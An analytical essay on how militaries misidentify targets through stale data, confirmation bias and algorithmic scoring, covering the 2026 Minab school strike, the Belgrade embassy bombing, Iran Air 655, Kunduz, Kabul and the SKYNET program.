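One intelligence officer did doubt the location. He learned of the nomination by chance, and remembered seeing information some years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that supported him. He could not pass it on before he left for a training course on 6 May, and he did not know that the building was already on the target list until he returned to his office on the afternoon of 7 May, hours before the attack. He could not reach his first contact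 in Naples, and a second officer there told him that the aircraft was on its way. People in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

Even this officer did not know that the building was an embassy. He objected only that it might be the wrong building. That should have been enough to stop the attack, but he had no formal way to raise the objection, and no senior manager heard it. The New York Times reported in June 1999 that the CIA's inspector general had found that the officer's concerns went unheeded.

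Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that the American explanation was unconvincing and that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. Many Chinese officials suspected a deliberate attack. In October 1999 Britain's *Observer* and Denmark's *Politiken* reported, citing unnamed sources, that NATO had hit the embassy on purpose because it was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army. The American and British governments denied this.

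Pickering argued that there was no plot because the United States had no motive and the errors occurred in three separate areas, some as early as 1997. The second point is weaker than it seems, because the embassy would have been missing from the old databases even if somebody had chosen it on purpose. Only the choice of building therefore needs an innocent explanation. The evidence for one is fairly good, since Pickering named the maps, landmarks and assumptions used, and an officer inside the system was trying to correct the location before the attack. But the account comes from the government that dropped the bombs, and outsiders have not seen the working papers.

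In testimony published as *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre pledged to change targeting procedures. Tenet promised faster database updates and said government agencies would report when a foreign embassy moved or opened. The reporting duty covered embassies, the type of building whose bombing had just caused a crisis. Diplomats regularly learn when an embassy moves, but few American officials would have reason to visit a new primary school in a provincial Iranian town.

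### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Just Security, a law and policy journal, estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were inside, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, says there were two missiles, both Tomahawks.

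The death toll remains uncertain. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Just Security gives a total of at least 165, including some parents. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the toll at 156, including 120 children. Torpey reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while a statement from Senator Gallego's office gives a total of at least 175, including about 120 children. The totals may differ partly because some counts include parents, but that cannot explain the gap between 120 and 168 children.

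The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on a site that was originally part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school's own entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times also found that the military watchtowers near the building had been removed and three public entrances opened, as The Jerusalem Post reports. The walls were brightly coloured, and a play area was visible on Google Earth. Reuters found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of the children and their activities, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

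The target data did not reflect any of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target, a label from when it belonged to the base. Sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used the agency's outdated information to create the coordinates. The case differs from Belgrade, where the building that was hit had never been a valid target. In Minab, the coordinates matched the building the agency had labelled, but its use had changed since then.

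Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May 2026 that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, for Reuters). An active base next door would explain why US forces attacked the area, but not why a missile hit a building with its own wall and gates. US no-strike rules also require a protected building to have its own entry even if it is inside a base.

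According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst had recorded the change years earlier, in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

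The 2019 note, like the 1997 report with the embassy's address, was accurate but not acted on. In both cases, the person who recorded the information had no part in preparing the later target. Failing to act on the Minab note was the more serious lapse, because the note was about the building itself and directly flagged the change. In July 2026 Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter in which he asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how analysts can report such concerns and why the school had stayed on the target list for years after the warning. He requested answers by 14 August.

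The imagery should also have raised doubts. The New York Times reported that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the wall and the separate entrances were already there. A person comparing them with pictures from 2013 could have seen the difference. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on estimating civilian harm normally requires imagery no more than 90 days old. Reporters have not established whether planners used the seven-year-old pictures for that estimate, but if they did, they broke the rule.

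The most damaging allegation, which CNN reported in July citing three sources, is that commanders ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and that the stated reason for bypassing them was "expediency". Analysts could not update all the information before the attacks began. According to Harici's account of the same report, a senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list, so at least one person had the formal power to hold back an outdated entry.

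Commanders could also have asked for vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies that US doctrine describes. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is not clear whether anyone requested vetting for this one.

All this comes from leaks, satellite pictures and letters, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. President Trump blamed Iran for the strike and later said he would accept whatever the investigation found. The White House promised in March that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, lawmakers say, and Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee responded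 with a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that his advisers had told staff to expect no publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

### The dispute over the part AI played

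Early reports mostly cleared the software. In March, officials thought it unlikely that AI or another intelligence system had made the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and explained that anyone working from old records could hardly have spotted the change without comparing satellite images from different years. That defence is weaker if CNN's sources are right about the alerts, because a warning that an entry is old is a reason to doubt it.

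In September Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the unreleased review, who described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's Maven Smart System. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm among the other causes. According to Bloomberg, some personnel had expected Maven to flag old data. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

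Both statements can be true. If Maven took an entry from the official database and displayed it accurately, it worked as designed. If its users believed that it also checked the age of each entry, they may not have checked the age themselves. Psychologists count this as automation bias too, because the user takes the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

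Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg described staff waiting for a warning that did not come, while CNN described commanders ignoring warnings. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but did not carry over into Maven, so only some people saw them. Or perhaps analysts saw the alerts, while commanders saw only a count of targets ready to strike. The logs of both systems would show which alerts existed for this entry, who opened them and whether they were still attached when an officer approved the target. Contracts and training materials would show whether Palantir had promised a check on the age of data or users had assumed there was one.

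The role of the language model is even less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that the school was one of them. The school had been on a target list for years, so a language model is unlikely to have discovered it, though Claude might still have ranked or summarised the entry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Researchers have since tested models on images of Minab, but those tests cannot show what a particular system did in February.

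The evidence so far suggests that old data was the main cause, that people missed several chances to correct it, and that reliance on software probably made them less likely to check it. No published evidence shows that a model misclassified the school.

### When an old label becomes a shortcut

The Minab entry was primarily a data failure, because it was correct in 2013 but had been wrong since at least 2016. An accurate entry would probably have saved the school, regardless of which software the planners used.

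Relying on the database entry became a shortcut when people had reason to think it might be out of date and used it anyway. The label is a good surface cue because most naval facilities stay naval, so a commander who strikes whatever the database lists as naval will usually be right. This rule fails for buildings that have changed hands, and the label alone doesn't show which ones have. A commander who follows the rule doesn't check the label's age, look for a newer photograph or ask an analyst, any of which might reveal the change.

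A counterfactual test can separate the two faults by giving staff two versions of the same entry that differ only in the date of the last observation, 2013 in one and last week in the other. If the staff handle both versions the same way, the date does not affect their decision and they are following the label. If they send the older version back for a fresh look but still strike the school because the new pictures are mislabelled, the data are at fault. On CNN's account the planners would have failed this test, although "expediency" suggests that at least some of them knew the risk and accepted it to save time.

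The fault is also spread over many years and many people. The analyst who entered the naval code made no mistake if the building was naval at the time. Those who reviewed the entry after 2016 and left it unchanged were more at fault, and the officers who approved it despite a warning were even more so. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires of attackers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, much as Tenet had said of database maintenance in 1999.

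No one has shown that any of this was shortcut learning. People seem to have relied on a stored label that someone had entered by hand, and better training data for a vision model would not have corrected it. Some targeting experts would rather have software compare each entry with public sources such as Google Maps. That check would at least have found the playground.

### The Enola Gay images

Software can also go wrong by reading a name literally, as happened at the Pentagon in 2025. Hegseth had ordered the armed forces to remove material promoting diversity, equity and inclusion from their websites. In March the Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images the military had marked for removal. Among them were photographs of the *Enola Gay*, the bomber that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima in 1945. Its pilot, Paul Tibbets, had named it after his mother.

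The list also included pictures of service members whose surname was Gay, and one of a dredging project whose caption named an engineer called Gay. These images had only that word in common, so a keyword search is by far the best explanation. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, later attributed some wrongful removals to AI tools and other software, but a simple text search without AI would produce the same pattern.

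The search used the word as a surface cue for a subject, a shortcut that failed when the word was part of a name. The error was easy to find and reverse. Reporters had the list itself and could compare thousands of flagged images to see what they had in common, so nobody had to reconstruct the error from strike damage.

### Police Park in Tehran

Trita Parsi, an Iran specialist at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, reported that a public park in Tehran called Police Park was bombed during the war. He inferred that targeting software had made the same kind of error, misclassifying the park as a police facility because its name contained the word "police".

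The park's name is real, and a program that searches a map for police sites could return it, just as a search for "gay" returned a bomber. But Parsi inferred this explanation from the name, and no public target record shows why anyone chose the park or whether it was the intended target. Israel and the United States were both bombing Iran, so anyone blaming a particular system would also need to establish whose weapon it was.

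A park with this name could be hit for several other reasons. Police officers or equipment may have been there, especially if the force had left its stations to avoid attack. The land may once have belonged to the police, which would explain the park's name, and an old label could have survived in a database, as in Minab. A missile aimed at a neighbouring building may have missed, or debris from an interception may have fallen there. A human analyst, rather than software, could have misread the map. Somebody may also have searched by name for the coordinates of a real police building and picked the wrong result. That would be closer to the Belgrade error, in which the intended target was real but its location was wrong.

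A suggestive name is weak evidence of a keyword error by itself, because a large bombing campaign will hit some places with such names by chance. US forces had struck 13,000 targets within a month. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of those strikes hit a harmless place for reasons unrelated to its name, and that 1% of harmless places have names that sound like the police or the army. There would then be about one such case without any keyword error, and people would notice and discuss it. The *Enola Gay* list is much more convincing than the single case of Police Park because it contained many items that shared only a word.

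The keyword theory would therefore become much more likely if strikes had hit parks, streets and squares named after the police more often than similar places nearby with neutral names. Reporters could check this with a street map and a reliable list of impact sites, without access to secret files.

The cause of the Police Park strike will remain unknown until one of the two militaries releases the target record, which would answer most of the question. If the record lists the park as a police facility and gives no evidence except its name, Parsi is right about the error, and the record's history would show whether a program or a person made the entry. An entry made before the software came into use would point to a person or an older database. If the planned aim point was somewhere else, the park's name did not cause the strike. If the record includes recent surveillance of police vehicles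 under the trees, the planners had evidence beyond the name, whether or not the attack was lawful.

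## Identification by appearance and behaviour

Police Park had a name on a map, but a moving car, an aircraft or a building seen from several miles away may not be in any database. Observers then have to decide what it is from how it looks and what it does. Appearance and behaviour are also surface cues, and observers tend to interpret them to fit what they already expect.

### How an expected story turns details into evidence

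A man who loads heavy containers into a car, makes a few stops and drives into a courtyard is usually making a delivery. But to analysts who have just heard that a bomber will set out in a similar car, the containers look like explosives and the stops look like meetings with accomplices. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Once observers have a label in mind, they read ambiguous signs as support for it, and they explain away contrary signs or miss them because they aren't looking for them.

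The odds method from name matching shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that, given the warning, the odds that this driver is a bomber are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Analysts then see six details that a bomber and a delivery driver are equally likely to show. Each detail should multiply the odds by 1, which leaves the probability at about 5%. If the analysts instead treat each detail as twice as likely for a bomber, they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to about 76%.

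The starting odds already include the warning, so analysts who also let it influence how they interpret every later detail are counting it repeatedly. One strong contrary sign could still correct much of the error. For example, a child might be a tenth as likely to climb into the car if it held a bomb as if it did not. That evidence would lower the 76% probability to 24%, but only if somebody noticed the child and weighed the evidence properly.

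Official inquiries examined three attacks in which something like this happened.

| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Kabul car, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Take-off from an airfield that fighters also used, a military identification code, silence on the radio | A large walled compound that fitted a spoken description | A white Toyota Corolla, its stops, and men loading containers |
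| Innocent explanation | A scheduled flight, running late; the code probably came from another aircraft | A hospital with a similar layout | An aid worker's rounds, and water for his family |
| Contrary evidence available | A code that airliners use, and a steady climb on the ship's displays | Coordinates that pointed elsewhere, and no hostile activity | The employer's identity, and a child on the video |
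| Check that failed | An officer passed on reports of a descent without reading his own display | Headquarters did not match the coordinates to the no-strike list | Nobody had the job of arguing that the driver was harmless |

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes after detecting the Airbus, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and the comments of his superiors, who disagreed about which mistakes mattered.

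The airliner was labelled hostile almost as soon as it took off. Standing guidance required American crews in the Gulf to identify "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", according to a less redacted copy from the U.S. Department of Defense. General George Crist, head of Central Command, ordered a correction after the disaster.

A sailor on the Vincennes soon replaced the general label with a more specific one by announcing that Flight 655 was an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a query with a code, and Flight 655 was answering in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But the sailor had also received a military Mode II code, 1100, which intelligence reports had linked to Iran's F-14 fighters. His equipment picked up replies from a set distance, and he had aimed it at Bandar Abbas. It would not follow the airliner unless he changed the setting by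 hand. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, and it never reappeared.

One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the label. The crew thought it unusual that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, many of which were sent on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

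Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to fire. He argued that the F-14 label made little difference because the ship would have treated an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. He added that an attacker might use a civilian code or hide in an air corridor. All of this is possible, but if an attacker would look exactly like an airliner, nothing an airliner does can show that it is harmless. The crew could then use only the base rate to tell them apart, and scheduled flights used that corridor regularly.

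The aircraft's altitude should have cast doubt on the story. In about the last half-minute before the order to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the contact was descending towards the ship. The ship's data tapes show that it was climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on his air-warfare officer, who had a small numerical display on his console. Crist wrote that a quick look at that display would have shown the climb. The officer, who later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports, passed them on without checking.

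Three other crew members believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. If they had all heard the same man shouting over the same circuit, their agreement added almost no evidence. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that the report had been pivotal, and on his advice the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn.

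A navy medical team attributed the false reports to stress, fatigue and what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of the story rejects data that do not fit. Later analysts have proposed that the crew may have used an outdated track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474 and the Sides numbered it 4131, and the data link between the ships kept 4131. The network then reassigned 4474 to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then typed in 4474 would have correctly read out that aircraft's figures instead of the airliner's.

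The reused number would explain where a falling altitude came from, which stress alone does not. But nobody has shown that the petty officer typed it, and his own display should have shown the climb. The two explanations also fit together well, because a crew that expected an attack would have had less reason to question a falling altitude than one that thought it was watching an airliner.

The inaccurate account of the aircraft's behaviour persisted for several weeks after the attack. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and travelling at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing, inside the corridor and travelling more slowly.

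### The hospital at Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence headquarters about 400 metres away that the Taliban had captured. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, summarised the military's inquiry that November, and Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016.

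The crew had the right coordinates. They had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and an equipment failure kept them from receiving updates in flight. A missile threat then forced them into a much wider orbit, which made their sensors less accurate, and the coordinates led them to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description from Afghan forces. An American controller on the ground was relaying that description by radio, but he could see neither the intended building nor the one the crew found.

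The description was of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which fitted the hospital well enough but would also have fitted many other large compounds. When the gunship moved closer, its sensors recovered and the coordinates pointed to the correct building. The crew noticed the discrepancy and asked the controller to describe the target again, but hearing the same description could not help them tell two similar compounds apart. Campbell said that the crew had become fixated on the description and stopped relying on the coordinates. They had also seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

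A simple, independent check was still available. The charity had sent its coordinates to the US military days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's location to headquarters at Bagram, where staff had access to the list, but nobody there realised that the two locations matched. In Belgrade, the same kind of check had failed because the embassy was not in the databases. At Kunduz the entry was correct, so the strike resulted from a failure to check as well as from the shortcut of identifying a building by its general shape.

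### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second bomber. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. That morning, drone operators saw one near an address they associated with the local branch of Islamic State, and followed it for about eight hours.

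The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity. He picked up colleagues, stopped at the charity's office and ran errands. In the afternoon he loaded containers of water to take home. The analysts thought the containers held explosives. A drone fired a missile as he pulled into his family's courtyard, killing him and nine relatives, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake.

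Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He reported that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. The analysts had spent the day looking for signs of a bomb. Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

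Longer observation did not help, because nearly everything Ahmadi did was consistent with both charity work and preparing an attack. Eight hours of such details may have felt like a lot of evidence. A few details could have distinguished the two explanations, chiefly who owned the office where he loaded the car. The charity worked there openly, but the strike team did not connect the address with it. One test would have been to show the same footage to analysts who had not heard the warning and ask them what he was doing.

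Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the possibility that, before the Kabul strike, an algorithm matched the loading of water into a car to a pattern from past car bombings. It compares this with an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that killed a grandmother and three girls after their family had loaded water into a car. No evidence has emerged that software selected either car. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that Maven did not assist in the Kabul strike.

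A member of the Maven team has drawn the opposite lesson, claiming that the ten civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software that detects people might have drawn attention to the child, but it could not have determined whether the containers held water, and the analysts' whole interpretation depended on that.

### What machine detection adds

Maven's vision models began by "just picking out objects from a digital screen", as Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The people watching the screen still had to judge whether a detected person was a fighter.

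The early models were bad even at detecting objects. Kraus relates that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). But the models also found people whom human viewers had missed, including someone hiding in bushes during a raid. Detecting more people and vehicles helps soldiers only if they can also tell which ones are dangerous.

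### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm worker, was on his way home from an olive press in a friend's van. American aircraft struck the van, then fired again as the men inside fled. Two of them died, and Barakat lost his right hand.

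Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an article for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the van carrying Barakat.

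If the van was detected as a vehicle, that detection was correct. The belief that it was hostile came from what happened next. *Documents show flaws in Pentagon's claim that U.S. spared civilians* (Estrin, 2023) covers the Pentagon's confidential review, which NPR obtained by suing. The van had driven through a spot where gunmen had just fired on American troops, and was heading towards other troops ahead. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of it. The van kept going, which the military took as proof of hostile intent.

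Photographs in the review show that the van travelled only 50 to 70 feet between the warning shots and the strike. Estrin assumes a speed of 15 miles an hour and calculates that the driver had two or three seconds to react in the dark. A frightened farm worker could have covered that distance in that time as easily as an attacker, so the failure to stop was hardly evidence of hostile intent. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm specialist who also commented on Minab, called the strike a misidentification.

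The pilot believed he saw explosions coming from the van, which would suggest it carried weapons, and fired a rocket at the fleeing men. The reviewers could not confirm what caused the explosions. Common Dreams calls the claim untrue and compares it with a similar Pentagon claim after the Kabul strike. In both cases, officials took the aftermath of their own attack as evidence that the target had been dangerous.

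The military rejected Barakat's claim, and there is no record that it contacted him. One of its documents recommended compiling secret intelligence to support the description of the men as combatants, but the Pentagon told NPR that it had no record of anyone doing so. It later opened a second review and has never released the results.

Better computer vision would not have prevented this error, because a more accurate detector would still have found the van. The detection may have contributed by bringing an unexplained vehicle to a commander's attention during a firefight. It is unknown whether he also took the alert as a sign of danger. On the public evidence, people inferred hostility from the van's position and movement, so the case does not show that Maven had learned a shortcut.

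### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether computer vision makes civilian deaths more or less likely overall. Airwars has tried to find out by comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's reporting that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed.

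The Intercept (2020) describes how Airwars built its database of every known American air or ground action in Somalia since 2007. Airwars researchers used official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media and internal military documents that journalists had obtained. For the new analysis, Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

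| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the last row could easily have arisen by chance, since the fractions imply only about 9 harmful strikes before and a little over 30 after.

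American policy changed in the same year, which is a larger obstacle to blaming Maven. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the rules for strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Intercept article, reports that the administration loosened those rules, allowed lower-ranking officers to approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could raise the number of strikes or the risk of each one, with or without AI.

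The timing suggests that policy had a large effect. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) attributes 34 strikes to US forces in the nine months of 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. Both periods average just under four strikes a month, so by Amnesty's count the pace rose before Maven arrived and did not change in its first year. Airwars counts strikes differently, but many of its 64 earlier strikes probably date from those nine months of 2017, so its "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones.

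The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when anyone relied on it. Kraus relates that the special forces in Somalia found the first version useless, disconnected it, and came to use it only later with a contractor's help. Some of the 153 later strikes must have had little or nothing to do with the software. For example, the date alone does not show whether Maven was involved in a strike from that period that killed a woman and a child in 2018. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of that strike, in which the investigators accepted that the two had died but found that the strike team had followed standard procedures.

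Shabibi acknowledges that working out AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved it. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is fair, and it counts against Palantir's statement to him that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The data do not show that Maven increased harm either.

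For a sound comparison, researchers would need a list of strikes showing whether a Maven detection contributed to each one, so they could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules and in the same months. Civilian deaths in both groups would also have to be investigated equally thoroughly. But the public record is shrinking. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

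## Scoring people by their resemblance to known fighters

In Kabul, analysts spent eight hours trying to identify one driver from his behaviour. Scoring software makes the same kind of inference about a whole population by comparing each person's phone use, contacts and movements with those of known fighters. Two such programs have become public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Israeli intelligence officers have described the other program, Lavender, as a source of names of people to bomb in Gaza, while the Israeli military says it is only a database.

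### From known fighters to a list of suspects

Developers start with labelled examples, the records of people analysts already believe to be fighters. They also need examples of people who are not fighters, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to keep a verified list of civilians. The NSA instead used a random sample of the population, which should contain very few targets if targets are rare.

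The developers then describe each person by a set of features. *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, summarises a guide to building such a "target machine". The guide, whose author commanded the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, lists features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. According to the guide, people choose the features at first and the machine later finds others itself.

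A machine-learning program looks for the combination of features that best separates known fighters from everyone else, and uses it to give each person a score. Somebody then chooses a threshold, which the data don't determine, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. A lower threshold puts more fighters on the list, but also more civilians.

A model can learn shortcuts from its input features, such as whether someone has recently changed phones. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of fighters and 3% of other people replace their phone within a few months. A new phone then multiplies the odds that its owner is a fighter by 10. In a war, civilians lose phones, share them and leave them behind, so the shares might become 60% and 50%, and a new phone would multiply the odds by only 1.2. A model trained on the peacetime records would still treat a new phone as strong evidence, even though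 half of all civilians now have one. Frequent changes of address fail in the same way once bombing has displaced most of the population.

Shared groups and contacts make some civilians resemble fighters even in peacetime. A fighter's brother may share his address, his family chat group and most of his contacts. All three follow from being his brother, though they look like separate signs of membership. An aid worker who arranges deliveries may phone local officials every day, travel between districts and join neighbourhood groups that include fighters. A model could learn to tell such people from fighters if its training data contained enough correctly labelled examples of them, but a random sample of the population will contain few.

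Wrong labels are harder to detect. If the developers label civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig people out of rubble, as fighters, the model will learn that an emergency crew's pattern of calls is suspicious. The learning method has worked correctly, and the fault is in the data. A test that uses the same labels will count each flagged rescue worker as a success.

### How many of the flagged people are real targets

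The share of flagged people who are real targets depends on the sensitivity *s*, which is the share of real targets that the system flags, the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of everyone else that it flags, and the base rate *p*:

share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction counts the real targets flagged, and the bottom counts everyone flagged. Take an invented population of 1,000,000 with 30,000 members of an armed group, so that *p* is 3%, and a system with a sensitivity of 90%. It flags 27,000 members and misses 3,000. The number of other people it flags depends on *f*:

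| False-positive rate *f* | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | about 3,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,700 | 74% |
| 5% | 48,500 | 36% |
| 10% | 97,000 | 22% |

A "10% error rate" could truthfully describe this system in any of the four rows, because it always misses 10% of the members. The phrase could also mean that 10% of the flags are wrong, as in the first row, where the system wrongly flags about 3,000 people. Or it could mean that the system flags 10% of non-members, as in the last row, where it wrongly flags 97,000. In the last row, 10% of all the ratings are also wrong, since the 97,000 wrong flags and 3,000 misses add up to a tenth of the population. A system that flagged nobody would have a lower error rate by that measure, at 3%.

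### SKYNET and the journalist

The most detailed public record of such a system is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency knew the phones of a few al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". It searched about 55 million phones that it had seen in Pakistan and that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. It used only metadata, which records a phone's calls and locations but not what anyone says. The search did not trace calls outward from known suspects.

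The NSA had seven known courier phones and measured 80 features of each phone's use, including the number of incoming calls a day. The couriers' phones had used more phone masts than those of typical Pakistani users, which showed that the couriers travelled more. Analysts tested the method by hiding one courier at a time, training the model on the rest and on 100,000 random phones, and checking whether it could find the hidden one. Their first model compared each phone with the couriers' average profile. When they set it to find half the couriers, it also flagged 20% of the other phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18%.

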